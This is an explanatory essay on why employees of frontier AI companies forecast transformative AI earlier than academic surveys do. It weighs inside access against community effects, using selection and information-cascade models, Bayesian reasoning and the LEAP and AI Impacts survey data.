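# Why staff at frontier AI companies expect transformative AI soon: inside knowledge or an insular community

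## The forecasts and the two explanations

People who work at the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say that AI will transform the economy within a few years. Surveys of academic researchers, and of panels that mix academics with economists, policy specialists and experienced forecasters, put comparable systems in the 2040s or 2050s. Commentators explain the difference in two main ways. Some say company staff know things outsiders do not, because they use models before release and see internal measurements of progress. Others say staff belong to a small community in and around San Francisco whose members reinforce one another's expectations.

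Frontier AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, as AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Surveys and speakers use very different versions of this definition, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the version used.

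A timeline is a person's forecast of when transformative AI or AGI will arrive. A full timeline assigns a probability to each date. Most public statements give only a year or a range of years, and it is often unclear whether the speaker means the most likely date or a plausible early one.

Forecasters also track a narrower measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model runs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put the 80% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. This means the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly three hours.

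### What company leaders forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made two forecasts, a year apart, that both point to 2027 or 2028. At Davos in January 2025 he estimated that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would arrive in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In a January 2026 essay he wrote that powerful AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor reported. He describes such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. He bases his case partly on the pace of progress so far, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*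 (June 2026) that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast much more. In December 2025 he said that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and in October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it might take two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) sets out this sequence, though other outlets cite different intermediate figures. In ten months, the later end of his range moved forward by about six years, from 2035 to 2029.

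Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In The Free Press Journal's version, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version in which the training knowledge ends in 1901 and the system must reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries. In April 2026 Hassabis still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, so his short forecast assumes that researchers will solve them quickly.

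When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article (2026). Around the same time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that he was open to slowing the company's pace of development. Altman's remark implies that he takes near-term progress seriously, but it doesn't include a forecast date. Brockman's hint is hard to compare with any survey because it leaves open what would count as AGI.

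### What the surveys put against them

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed authors at top AI venues since 2016. Its central question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In October 2023, 2,778 authors gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, as Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents to that survey gave a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They answered in December 2024, so the newest median in the series was more than eighteen months old when it appeared.

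AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the newest round, the forecast reached even odds in 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. The two milestones seem nearly equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks, and AI Impacts says it does not fully know why the answers differ so much. Quoting 2042 as "the view of AI researchers" leaves out the much later forecast from the same survey.

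The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a smaller and more varied group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey's strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

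The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. News reports tend to omit the condition and say only that experts expect it by 2050. Experts put 25% of the conditional probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in the later 2050s by linear interpolation. This is only an approximation, because it combines medians of separate answers, but it shows that citing 2050 slightly understates how far the panel's forecast is from those of Amodei and Hassabis.

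### Leaders, staff and "industry"

Comparing Amodei's forecast with a survey median compares one executive with many researchers and leaves out ordinary engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Three groups are easy to confuse here. Company leaders are a few people who speak to investors, governments and the press. Company staff number in the thousands, and few of them publish forecasts. "Industry" respondents in a survey can be anyone who works for a company, including a data scientist at a bank who has never seen an unreleased model.

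Leaders may also say different things in public and in private. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear privately. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, executives' public statements don't reliably reflect what staff think, and staff views differ between the two companies.

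The surveys also don't cleanly separate industry insiders from outsiders. LEAP counts industry leaders among its experts. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. The best early hint that there is a gap among working researchers, and not only between chief executives and professors, comes from interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers at frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI capabilities.

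### The access explanation

Under the access explanation, company staff have short timelines because they see evidence that outsiders do not, which economists call a private signal. The best-known version of this idea appears in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs, could see what was coming. He expected AGI, meaning AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level, as soon as 2027.

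Outsiders noticed how much the argument depended on trust. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner responded to the shortage of training data partly by assuring readers that insiders were optimistic. Kannegieter allowed that labs might be holding back breakthroughs, but he cited a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the models behind closed doors were "not that far ahead" of the ones the public could use for free. He asked the labs to publish whatever they had. Murati's remark dates from 2024 and describes the models of one company, and staff can also see things other than models before the public does.

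A more recent version of the claim concerns how the work is done. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes staff at leading companies delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems, with some delegating all their coding, and notes that the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Outsiders can test a released model on a benchmark, but it is much harder for them to learn how many weeks of a research project the model saved.

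METR got a partial look inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when four of its researchers spent eleven weeks there. They concluded on 5 November that AI development at the company was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Several independent forecasters immediately changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of such a system before 2029.

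This is what one would expect if inside evidence drives short timelines, since outsiders who get some of that evidence would move their forecasts towards those of insiders. But most of these outsiders got it second-hand. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR itself would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

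### The community explanation

According to the community explanation, staff expect transformative AI soon because their social circle reinforces the belief. An engineer hears the same forecast from colleagues, friends and former colleagues at rival labs, and takes each repetition as fresh confirmation, although most of these people learned it from one another. Economists call the extreme case an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgments until many agreeing opinions rest on very little evidence.

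Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, calls the shared expectation the "San Francisco Consensus", a phrase critics have since adopted. At a conference in Paris in July 2025, he said that a group of people he works with, all in San Francisco, "have all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world will change within two to six years, with three as the average. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* records that he then said the group did agree, but that it was "not necessarily true that the consensus is true". Schmidt includes himself in the group. At Harvard that December, he said AI that learns on its own was four years away, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*.

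Sadki draws the sceptical conclusion more firmly than Schmidt does. He notes that Silicon Valley has predicted imminent breakthroughs in AI for decades, and suggests that today's optimism might come from an echo chamber. Mother Jones makes a related point about the people who warn of AI catastrophe, calling them "a small world" and giving the example of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. This matters for the METR episode, because when forecasters who trust METR revise their views together, the revision looks the same whether they are responding to good evidence or to people they already know and believe.

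Aschenbrenner's sentence about the few hundred people also fits both explanations, because those he says see furthest ahead are the ones who live closest together. A survey that finds only that timelines are shorter in San Francisco than elsewhere can't show which explanation is right.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This is awkward for simple versions of both explanations, because neither shared evidence nor a shared workplace produces agreement by itself.

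### Four rivals

Both explanations assume that working at a frontier company changes what a person believes. Selection would produce the gap without any such change, because people who already hold short timelines are more likely to seek jobs at these companies, get hired and stay. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has less reason to move to San Francisco to build it.

Outsiders most often cite money as a rival explanation. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement for his company, and Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. Coxon insists that the alarm among the people building AI is sincere and "not a marketing stunt", but people can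 sincerely come to believe what is in their financial interest.

Different definitions, rather than different beliefs, might explain some of the gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026 among 103 researchers who had published on AI. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll is small and the respondents may not be typical, but LEAP's much stricter definition surely explains part of the difference between these answers and LEAP's forecast of 2050.

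Different definitions cannot fully explain the disagreement, however. Amodei's standard at Davos in January 2025, "almost all humans at almost all tasks," was close to AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, though somewhat weaker. He forecast 2027 or 2028, while AI Impacts' respondents, surveyed only a month earlier, gave a median of 2042. The slightly easier wording probably does not account for a gap of about fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions drive some of the disagreement about AGI, but that much of it remains when definitions and information are held constant.

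Company staff may also simply pay closer attention to public evidence. A professor with a full teaching load may not follow benchmark results, papers and product releases week by week. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, ran a survey on how AI would progress in 2025 that was open to people outside the frontier labs. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants were about right on benchmark scores, and that their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who volunteer for such a survey probably cared about AI progress already, so selection may have affected these results too.

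In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) criticized forecasters who revised their views after METR's visit to Anthropic. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace in public for some time, and that "you should have made a lot of these updates months ago". If he is right, much of what looks like privileged knowledge was available to anyone willing to believe the companies. Outsiders may have had good reason for doubt, though, since the companies profit from being believed.

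## Theory: what each explanation predicts

How much an outsider should learn from the beliefs of company staff depends on how the staff came to hold them. New evidence, skewed recruitment and conversation among friends can each lead a company's staff to put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 50% on average, while the wider profession puts it at 10%. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the relevant math decades ago for unrelated subjects such as restaurants and seed corn.

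### Evidence that only insiders see

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person revises a belief in light of evidence. It is easiest to apply using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A researcher who gives "transformative AI by 2030" a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. To revise them, she multiplies by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To reach 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, she needs a likelihood ratio of 9.

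Suppose she joins a lab and watches an unreleased model complete a research project that would take a person a week. She might put the probability of a new employee seeing this at 45% if transformative AI is coming by 2030, and 5% if it is not. The ratio is then 9, and she should move to 50%. But if she thinks the probabilities are 60% and 30%, the ratio is only 2 and she should move to about 18%. How impressive the model looks matters less than how surprising its performance would be if transformative AI were decades away, and two people who watch the same demonstration can disagree about that.

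Bayes' rule also implies that the researcher should not expect inside evidence to change her forecast on average. In the first version of the example, she has a 9% chance of seeing the striking result and raising her forecast to 50%. She has a 91% chance of not seeing it and should then lower her forecast to about 6%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the 10% she started with. If she expected a job at the lab to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it before she started. Staff at all the companies may shorten their timelines together in a good year, because they see related results. But over many years, private evidence should sometimes lengthen timelines, and staff should sometimes become more sceptical before outsiders do. If that never happens, either the companies' results have beaten their own staff's expectations year after year, or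 something besides evidence is changing the staff's forecasts.

### Selection without learning

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers are sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 and the other 900 are sure that it won't. The frontier companies recruit 18% of the believers and 2% of the doubters, so they hire 18 of each. A survey of the staff would find an average probability of 50%, although nobody has learned anything. The average would be the same if 36 typical researchers had joined, each putting the probability at 10%, and then seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Believers are nine times as likely to be hired, which changes the odds as much as that evidence would. Outside the companies, 82 of the remaining 964 researchers are believers, or 8.5%, so selection barely changes the larger group.

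In these two examples, one survey would find everybody at 50% and the other would find half the staff at 0% and half at 100%. Answers from real groups are much less tidy, but Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, tried to use their distribution to explain a similar gap. She used public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for people working specifically on AGI was eighteen years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, and about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

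Grace considered how each of three causes would affect the curve of predicted dates. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, might shrink every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' curve resemble the early part of the other researchers' curve. Expertise might narrow the range of dates, or rule out certain dates that only uninformed people predict. She concluded that all of these would "lead to pretty similar looking graphs" and that she couldn't infer much from them. There were also only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

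AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as depending on both their knowledge of AI and somewhat independent factors such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, experts will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they had the same knowledge. AI Impacts reasoned that the bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' predictions, which was about two decades for AGI researchers and other AI researchers. It also expected most of the bias to be in the smaller, selected group, for the reason the 8.5% figure illustrates. It could not rule out that expertise explains the gap instead.

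Even if people who already expected transformative AI soon were more likely to join frontier companies, their forecasts could still be right. Some researchers may have understood the public evidence earlier than their colleagues and joined because of it. They would have had short timelines, and good reasons for them, before joining. This selection casts doubt on staff forecasts only to the extent that people joined for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as temperament or enthusiasm for the technology.

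Companies choose people too. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how members of a firm come to think alike, often without anyone intending it. Firms screen applicants, applicants sort themselves, and managers direct what employees learn together. An earlier working paper by Van den Steen gave a motive for the sorting. When performance depends on making correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they trust them to do the right thing. The 2010 model implies that shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees, and in firms where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions. It also implies that the beliefs outlast the people who first held them. A frontier AI company whose chief executive publicly forecasts AGI within three years fits these conditions well. We would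 therefore expect senior staff to hold shorter timelines than junior staff, but the access explanation predicts the same, because senior staff usually have access to more information.

### How a crowd can follow two people

The community explanation needs a mechanism by which intelligent people come to agree on something that few of them have checked. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes one, the information cascade, in which rational people can sensibly copy those who chose before them.

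In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is right with probability *p*, and sees what everyone before her chose but not why. The first person follows her signal, so suppose it is favourable and she adopts. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal is favourable he also adopts, and if it is unfavourable the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. A third person who sees two adoptions should adopt even if her own signal is unfavourable, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. Since she would have adopted in either case, her choice gives the fourth person no new information, so he and everyone after him should also adopt, whatever their own signals.

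The chance that a long queue settles on the right choice is p(1 + p) / 2(1 − p + p²). When each signal is right 75% of the time, this comes to 81%, so a queue of a thousand people does only slightly better than one person relying on her own signal. If the thousand people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would almost certainly have been right. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that even when signals are close to worthless, the chance of no cascade after ten people is below 0.1%.

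Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives a starker example with two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Of 100 people, 99 have private signals that favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. Every later person is in the same position, so all 100 eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. The second person's decision to ignore her signal is sensible, but it deprives everyone behind her of the information. Banerjee called this harm the "herd externality". He noted that people might all agree, before knowing their place in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. The equivalent for AI forecasts would be to collect people's predicted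 dates before they hear anyone else's.

Who speaks first matters a good deal. If the best-informed person speaks first, the second person defers to her, and everyone after them relies on her information alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second then uses his own information. A respected researcher who announces an early date for transformative AI before others speak could therefore lead colleagues who know almost as much to defer instead of using their own information.

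Cascades also break easily. When people conform because others punish dissent, because they gain from doing what others do, or because they like to fit in, the agreement grows firmer as more people join. A cascade doesn't, because it still rests on the evidence of the first few people. A public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer as a possible example a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Use rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. One badly disappointing model could abruptly lengthen short timelines in San Francisco if they rest on a cascade, but disappointments might change very little if the timelines rest on social penalties for doubt.

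Public signals also tend to correct mistaken cascades. If private signals are right 75% of the time, the chance that a cascade is right rises from 81% to 86% when one signal per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% when ten do. AI companies release models often, and outsiders test them. A false belief about what current models can do therefore shouldn't last long, but no comparable test can correct a belief about 2030 until the date is close.

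The cascade model fits AI companies imperfectly in two respects. First, people in a cascade see others' choices but not their reasons, whereas engineers argue about reasons all the time. When people can see one another's signals, enough contrary evidence eventually changes the majority's view. Confidentiality restores some of the conditions for a cascade, because employees of rival companies can tell each other what year they expect AGI but may not be free to share the measurements behind it. Second, a forecast isn't a choice between two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the correct one. An engineer who says 2031 when her friends say 2029 is revealing some of her own evidence. A strict cascade is therefore more plausible for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take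 a job at a lab, than for forecast dates. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that watching other people can combine information efficiently or block learning completely. Experiments can test which of these happens among real people.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A community can also give good evidence too much weight without anyone copying anyone else's opinion. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI soon, then sees an internal result with a likelihood ratio of 3, which should take her to 25%. A colleague mentions that he has moved to 25% as well. If she treats his opinion as separate evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by 3 again and arrives at 50%. But he moved because of the same result, so she is twice as confident as she should be, even though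 both of them are honest and the evidence is real. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this problem for a decision-maker who consults several experts who share some information.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case assumes that all *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of *n* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/n. With correlation, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to the variance of the average of *m* independent forecasts gives

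m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 staff whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 100/50.5, or about 2. Ten staff would count as 1.8 independent opinions, so the other ninety add almost nothing. The value of *m* never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people one asks. At a correlation of 0.1, the 100 staff count as about nine independent opinions, and the limit is ten.

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of company staff are, and the formula also applies to their critics. Academics read the same papers and attend the same conferences. If the errors of the 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a correlation of only 0.1, their answers would also carry about as much information as ten independent opinions. The size of a survey is therefore a poor reason to prefer one group to the other.

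The formula gives the number of independent opinions, not how good each one is. A hundred people who read the same accurate thermometer will all be right, although together they have taken only one reading. If an internal scaling curve really does show that a company is two years from AGI, everyone who has seen the curve will agree for the same reason. A true shared signal, a cascade and selective hiring would each lead staff to agree, so their agreement alone doesn't show which of these produced it.

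### Why open disagreement is a puzzle

Disagreement between staff and outsiders is more informative because of a theorem in the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

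For example, say an insider and an outsider both start at 10%. The insider sees a model's results, which have a likelihood ratio of 9, and moves to 50%. The outsider sees independent evidence that points the other way, perhaps a careful study in which AI tools barely raised the output of ordinary firms. Its likelihood ratio is 1/3, so he moves to about 4%. They then tell each other their numbers. Each knows where the other started and trusts the other to reason well, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. Both multiply the original odds of 1 to 9 by 9 and by 1/3, which gives 1 to 3, so both end at 25% without the insider revealing the results. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson make the same point in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, where they call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" (quoted in Econlib, 2015).

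Company staff and academics know roughly what the other group forecasts and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. Hidden evidence alone can't sustain an open disagreement between people who share their priors and trust each other's reasoning, because they can infer the strength of the evidence from the forecast. The access explanation therefore needs a further assumption to account for even the present gap. The most likely one is that outsiders don't trust the forecasts because they suspect staff of salesmanship or of counting the same evidence twice. That suspicion is reasonable, and if it explains the gap, the remedy is to publish the evidence so that outsiders can assess it without having to trust staff.

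If a company publishes what moved its staff, and outsiders study it and still disagree as much as before, then hidden evidence can't have been the cause of the disagreement. Different priors might be, and a company can end up with people whose priors are unusual through selection. Staff might also be overcounting what they hear from one another. Some disagreements among AI experts seem to survive exposure to the other side's case. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and the readings did not change their beliefs significantly. This is weak evidence about timelines, because the survey dealt mainly with risk and reading a short text is different from seeing new measurements.

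Defenders of the access explanation can fairly reply that some evidence is hard to publish, such as an engineer's sense, after months of daily use, of which tasks a model can be trusted with. They can also point out that staff keep gaining new private evidence, because by the time a company releases one model they are working with the next. If that lead stays constant, the gap between staff and outsiders' forecasts would persist even if every result eventually became public. Outsiders' forecasts today should therefore be compared with staff forecasts from a little while ago, and the length of the lead matters. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that an employee's information would give a well-connected outsider about 2.5 months of foresight. The median forecast in AI Impacts'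 surveys moved about nineteen years earlier between 2016 and the end of 2024. At that pace, a 2.5-month lead would account for about half a year of the roughly fifteen-year gap between Amodei's forecast and the survey median. A single dramatic result could shift forecasts by far more than the average pace suggests, but it could explain the gap only if outsiders did not soon see it for themselves.

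### Predictions that can be checked

Researchers who study social networks also struggle to explain why friends resemble each other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then change weight, and an observer might wrongly conclude that one influenced the other. Friends may also share surroundings that affect them both. At AI companies, selection corresponds to friendship based on a common trait, access to the same models corresponds to shared surroundings, and the community explanation corresponds to real influence between friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observers can't in general tell influence from similarity, or from the effects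 of people's own traits, without strong assumptions. They also showed that simple imitation can create a substantial correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices even when the two have no intrinsic connection. So if staff with a particular background have the shortest timelines, the background may not be the reason.

More useful evidence comes from studying the same people at different times, or people who have only one of the two influences. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole gap.

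| What to observe | Access | Community | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after joining | Typical of the profession before; change soon after the person sees internal results, and sometimes lengthen | Shorten gradually as the person makes friends in the field; may start before the job | Already short before the person applies; no change afterwards |
| Forecasts after leaving | Stay put at first, while outsiders catch up; no more early revisions | Lengthen if the person leaves the social circle; stay short if the friends remain | No change; those who leave soonest held longer timelines from the start |
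| After a model's release | Outsiders move towards staff, who barely move | Gap remains; a clear disappointment may lengthen staff timelines suddenly | Both groups move by similar amounts; gap remains |
| Other cities | Staff in London agree with staff in San Francisco; San Franciscans without access agree with outsiders elsewhere | San Franciscans in the same circle agree with staff; staff in distant offices hold longer timelines | Staff agree wherever they live; others in San Francisco differ only if believers tend to move there |
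| Near-term and long-term questions | Gap is clearest on the next few months | Gap is clearest on distant dates, where no result corrects the group | Gap is clearest on distant dates, where temperament counts for most |
| Accuracy | Staff beat equally attentive outsiders, mostly on near-term questions; their errors fall on both sides | Staff are more confident but no more accurate; their errors lean the same way | Staff do no better than outsiders with the same knowledge; their errors lean early if optimism drew them in |

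Several of these predictions coincide. The access and community explanations both predict that people's forecasts shorten after they join a company. Only the timing distinguishes the two, so testing them requires surveying new employees repeatedly in their first months. Access and selection both predict that staff in London and San Francisco agree. Community and selection both predict that the gap will remain after a model's release and that staff will forecast no better than equally knowledgeable outsiders. The comparison between cities is also imperfect because people outside the companies can have some access too. Buck reports hearing a lot of news about frontier companies from friends who work there and from rumour. A San Franciscan with short timelines and no job at a lab may have picked up both the belief and some evidence for it at the same parties.

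Accuracy seems the most direct test, but it works only for questions that will be settled soon. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on predicting AGI. Its arrival date will be a single outcome, so if staff errors are highly correlated, nearly all of them will turn out right or wrong together, and one success would be weak evidence that they had reasoned well. A record of many shorter forecasts would be better evidence, although someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be wrong about 2030.

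The explanations can also all be true of the same person. Suppose the typical researcher gives 10%, but the kind who joins a frontier company already gives 25%. At the company she sees results with a likelihood ratio of 2, which takes her to 40%. She then hears colleagues repeat those results, counts the repetition as new evidence, and raises her odds by another factor of 1.5, to 50%. Selection, access and community have multiplied her odds by 3, 2 and 1.5, which gives the same total factor of 9. An outsider who wanted to use only her evidence should multiply his own odds by 2, which would take him from 10% to about 18%.

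The causes also reinforce one another. Believers hire people who agree with them, and the more uniform the group becomes, the more often it repeats each new result. Impressive results also draw in more believers. Proof that selection operates doesn't show that the staff lack good evidence, and even a real information lead may still be too small to justify the dates they predict.

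## Surveys of company staff, academics and other forecasters

All of these predictions assume that company staff and outsiders expect different dates. The difference is clear for chief executives, but evidence about their employees has to come mostly from surveys. LEAP, which includes both company staff and academics, found almost no difference between people in industry and everyone else. It could easily have missed one, though, because it reached only twenty people at the best-known companies.

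### Who is on the LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute built the panel and reports its first three surveys, from the summer and autumn of 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

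Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. An employee who exaggerates AI progress to help the company would therefore lower his chance of a prize.

To find industry experts, the institute listed contributors to leading models, which it ranked by training compute and by scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. It also picked technical staff at heavily funded AI companies that don't build frontier language models, such as Databricks, Waymo and Anduril. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and fewer than 20 may build frontier models, since Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. Another 21 worked at other prominent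 AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The other 35 reached the panel by other routes, such as lists of computer scientists or recommendations from people the institute had invited.

### 32 differences in 408 comparisons

Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups on every forecast where one direction clearly means faster progress. There were 68 such forecasts, drawn from 14 questions, most with several dates and a low, middle and high estimate for each. Testing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the groups had identical views, about 20 would be significant by chance.

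Murphy and colleagues consider this close to what chance would produce. They say it casts doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress while employees of AI companies are optimistic. The experts did disagree. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. But which of the four groups an expert belonged to did little to predict the answer.

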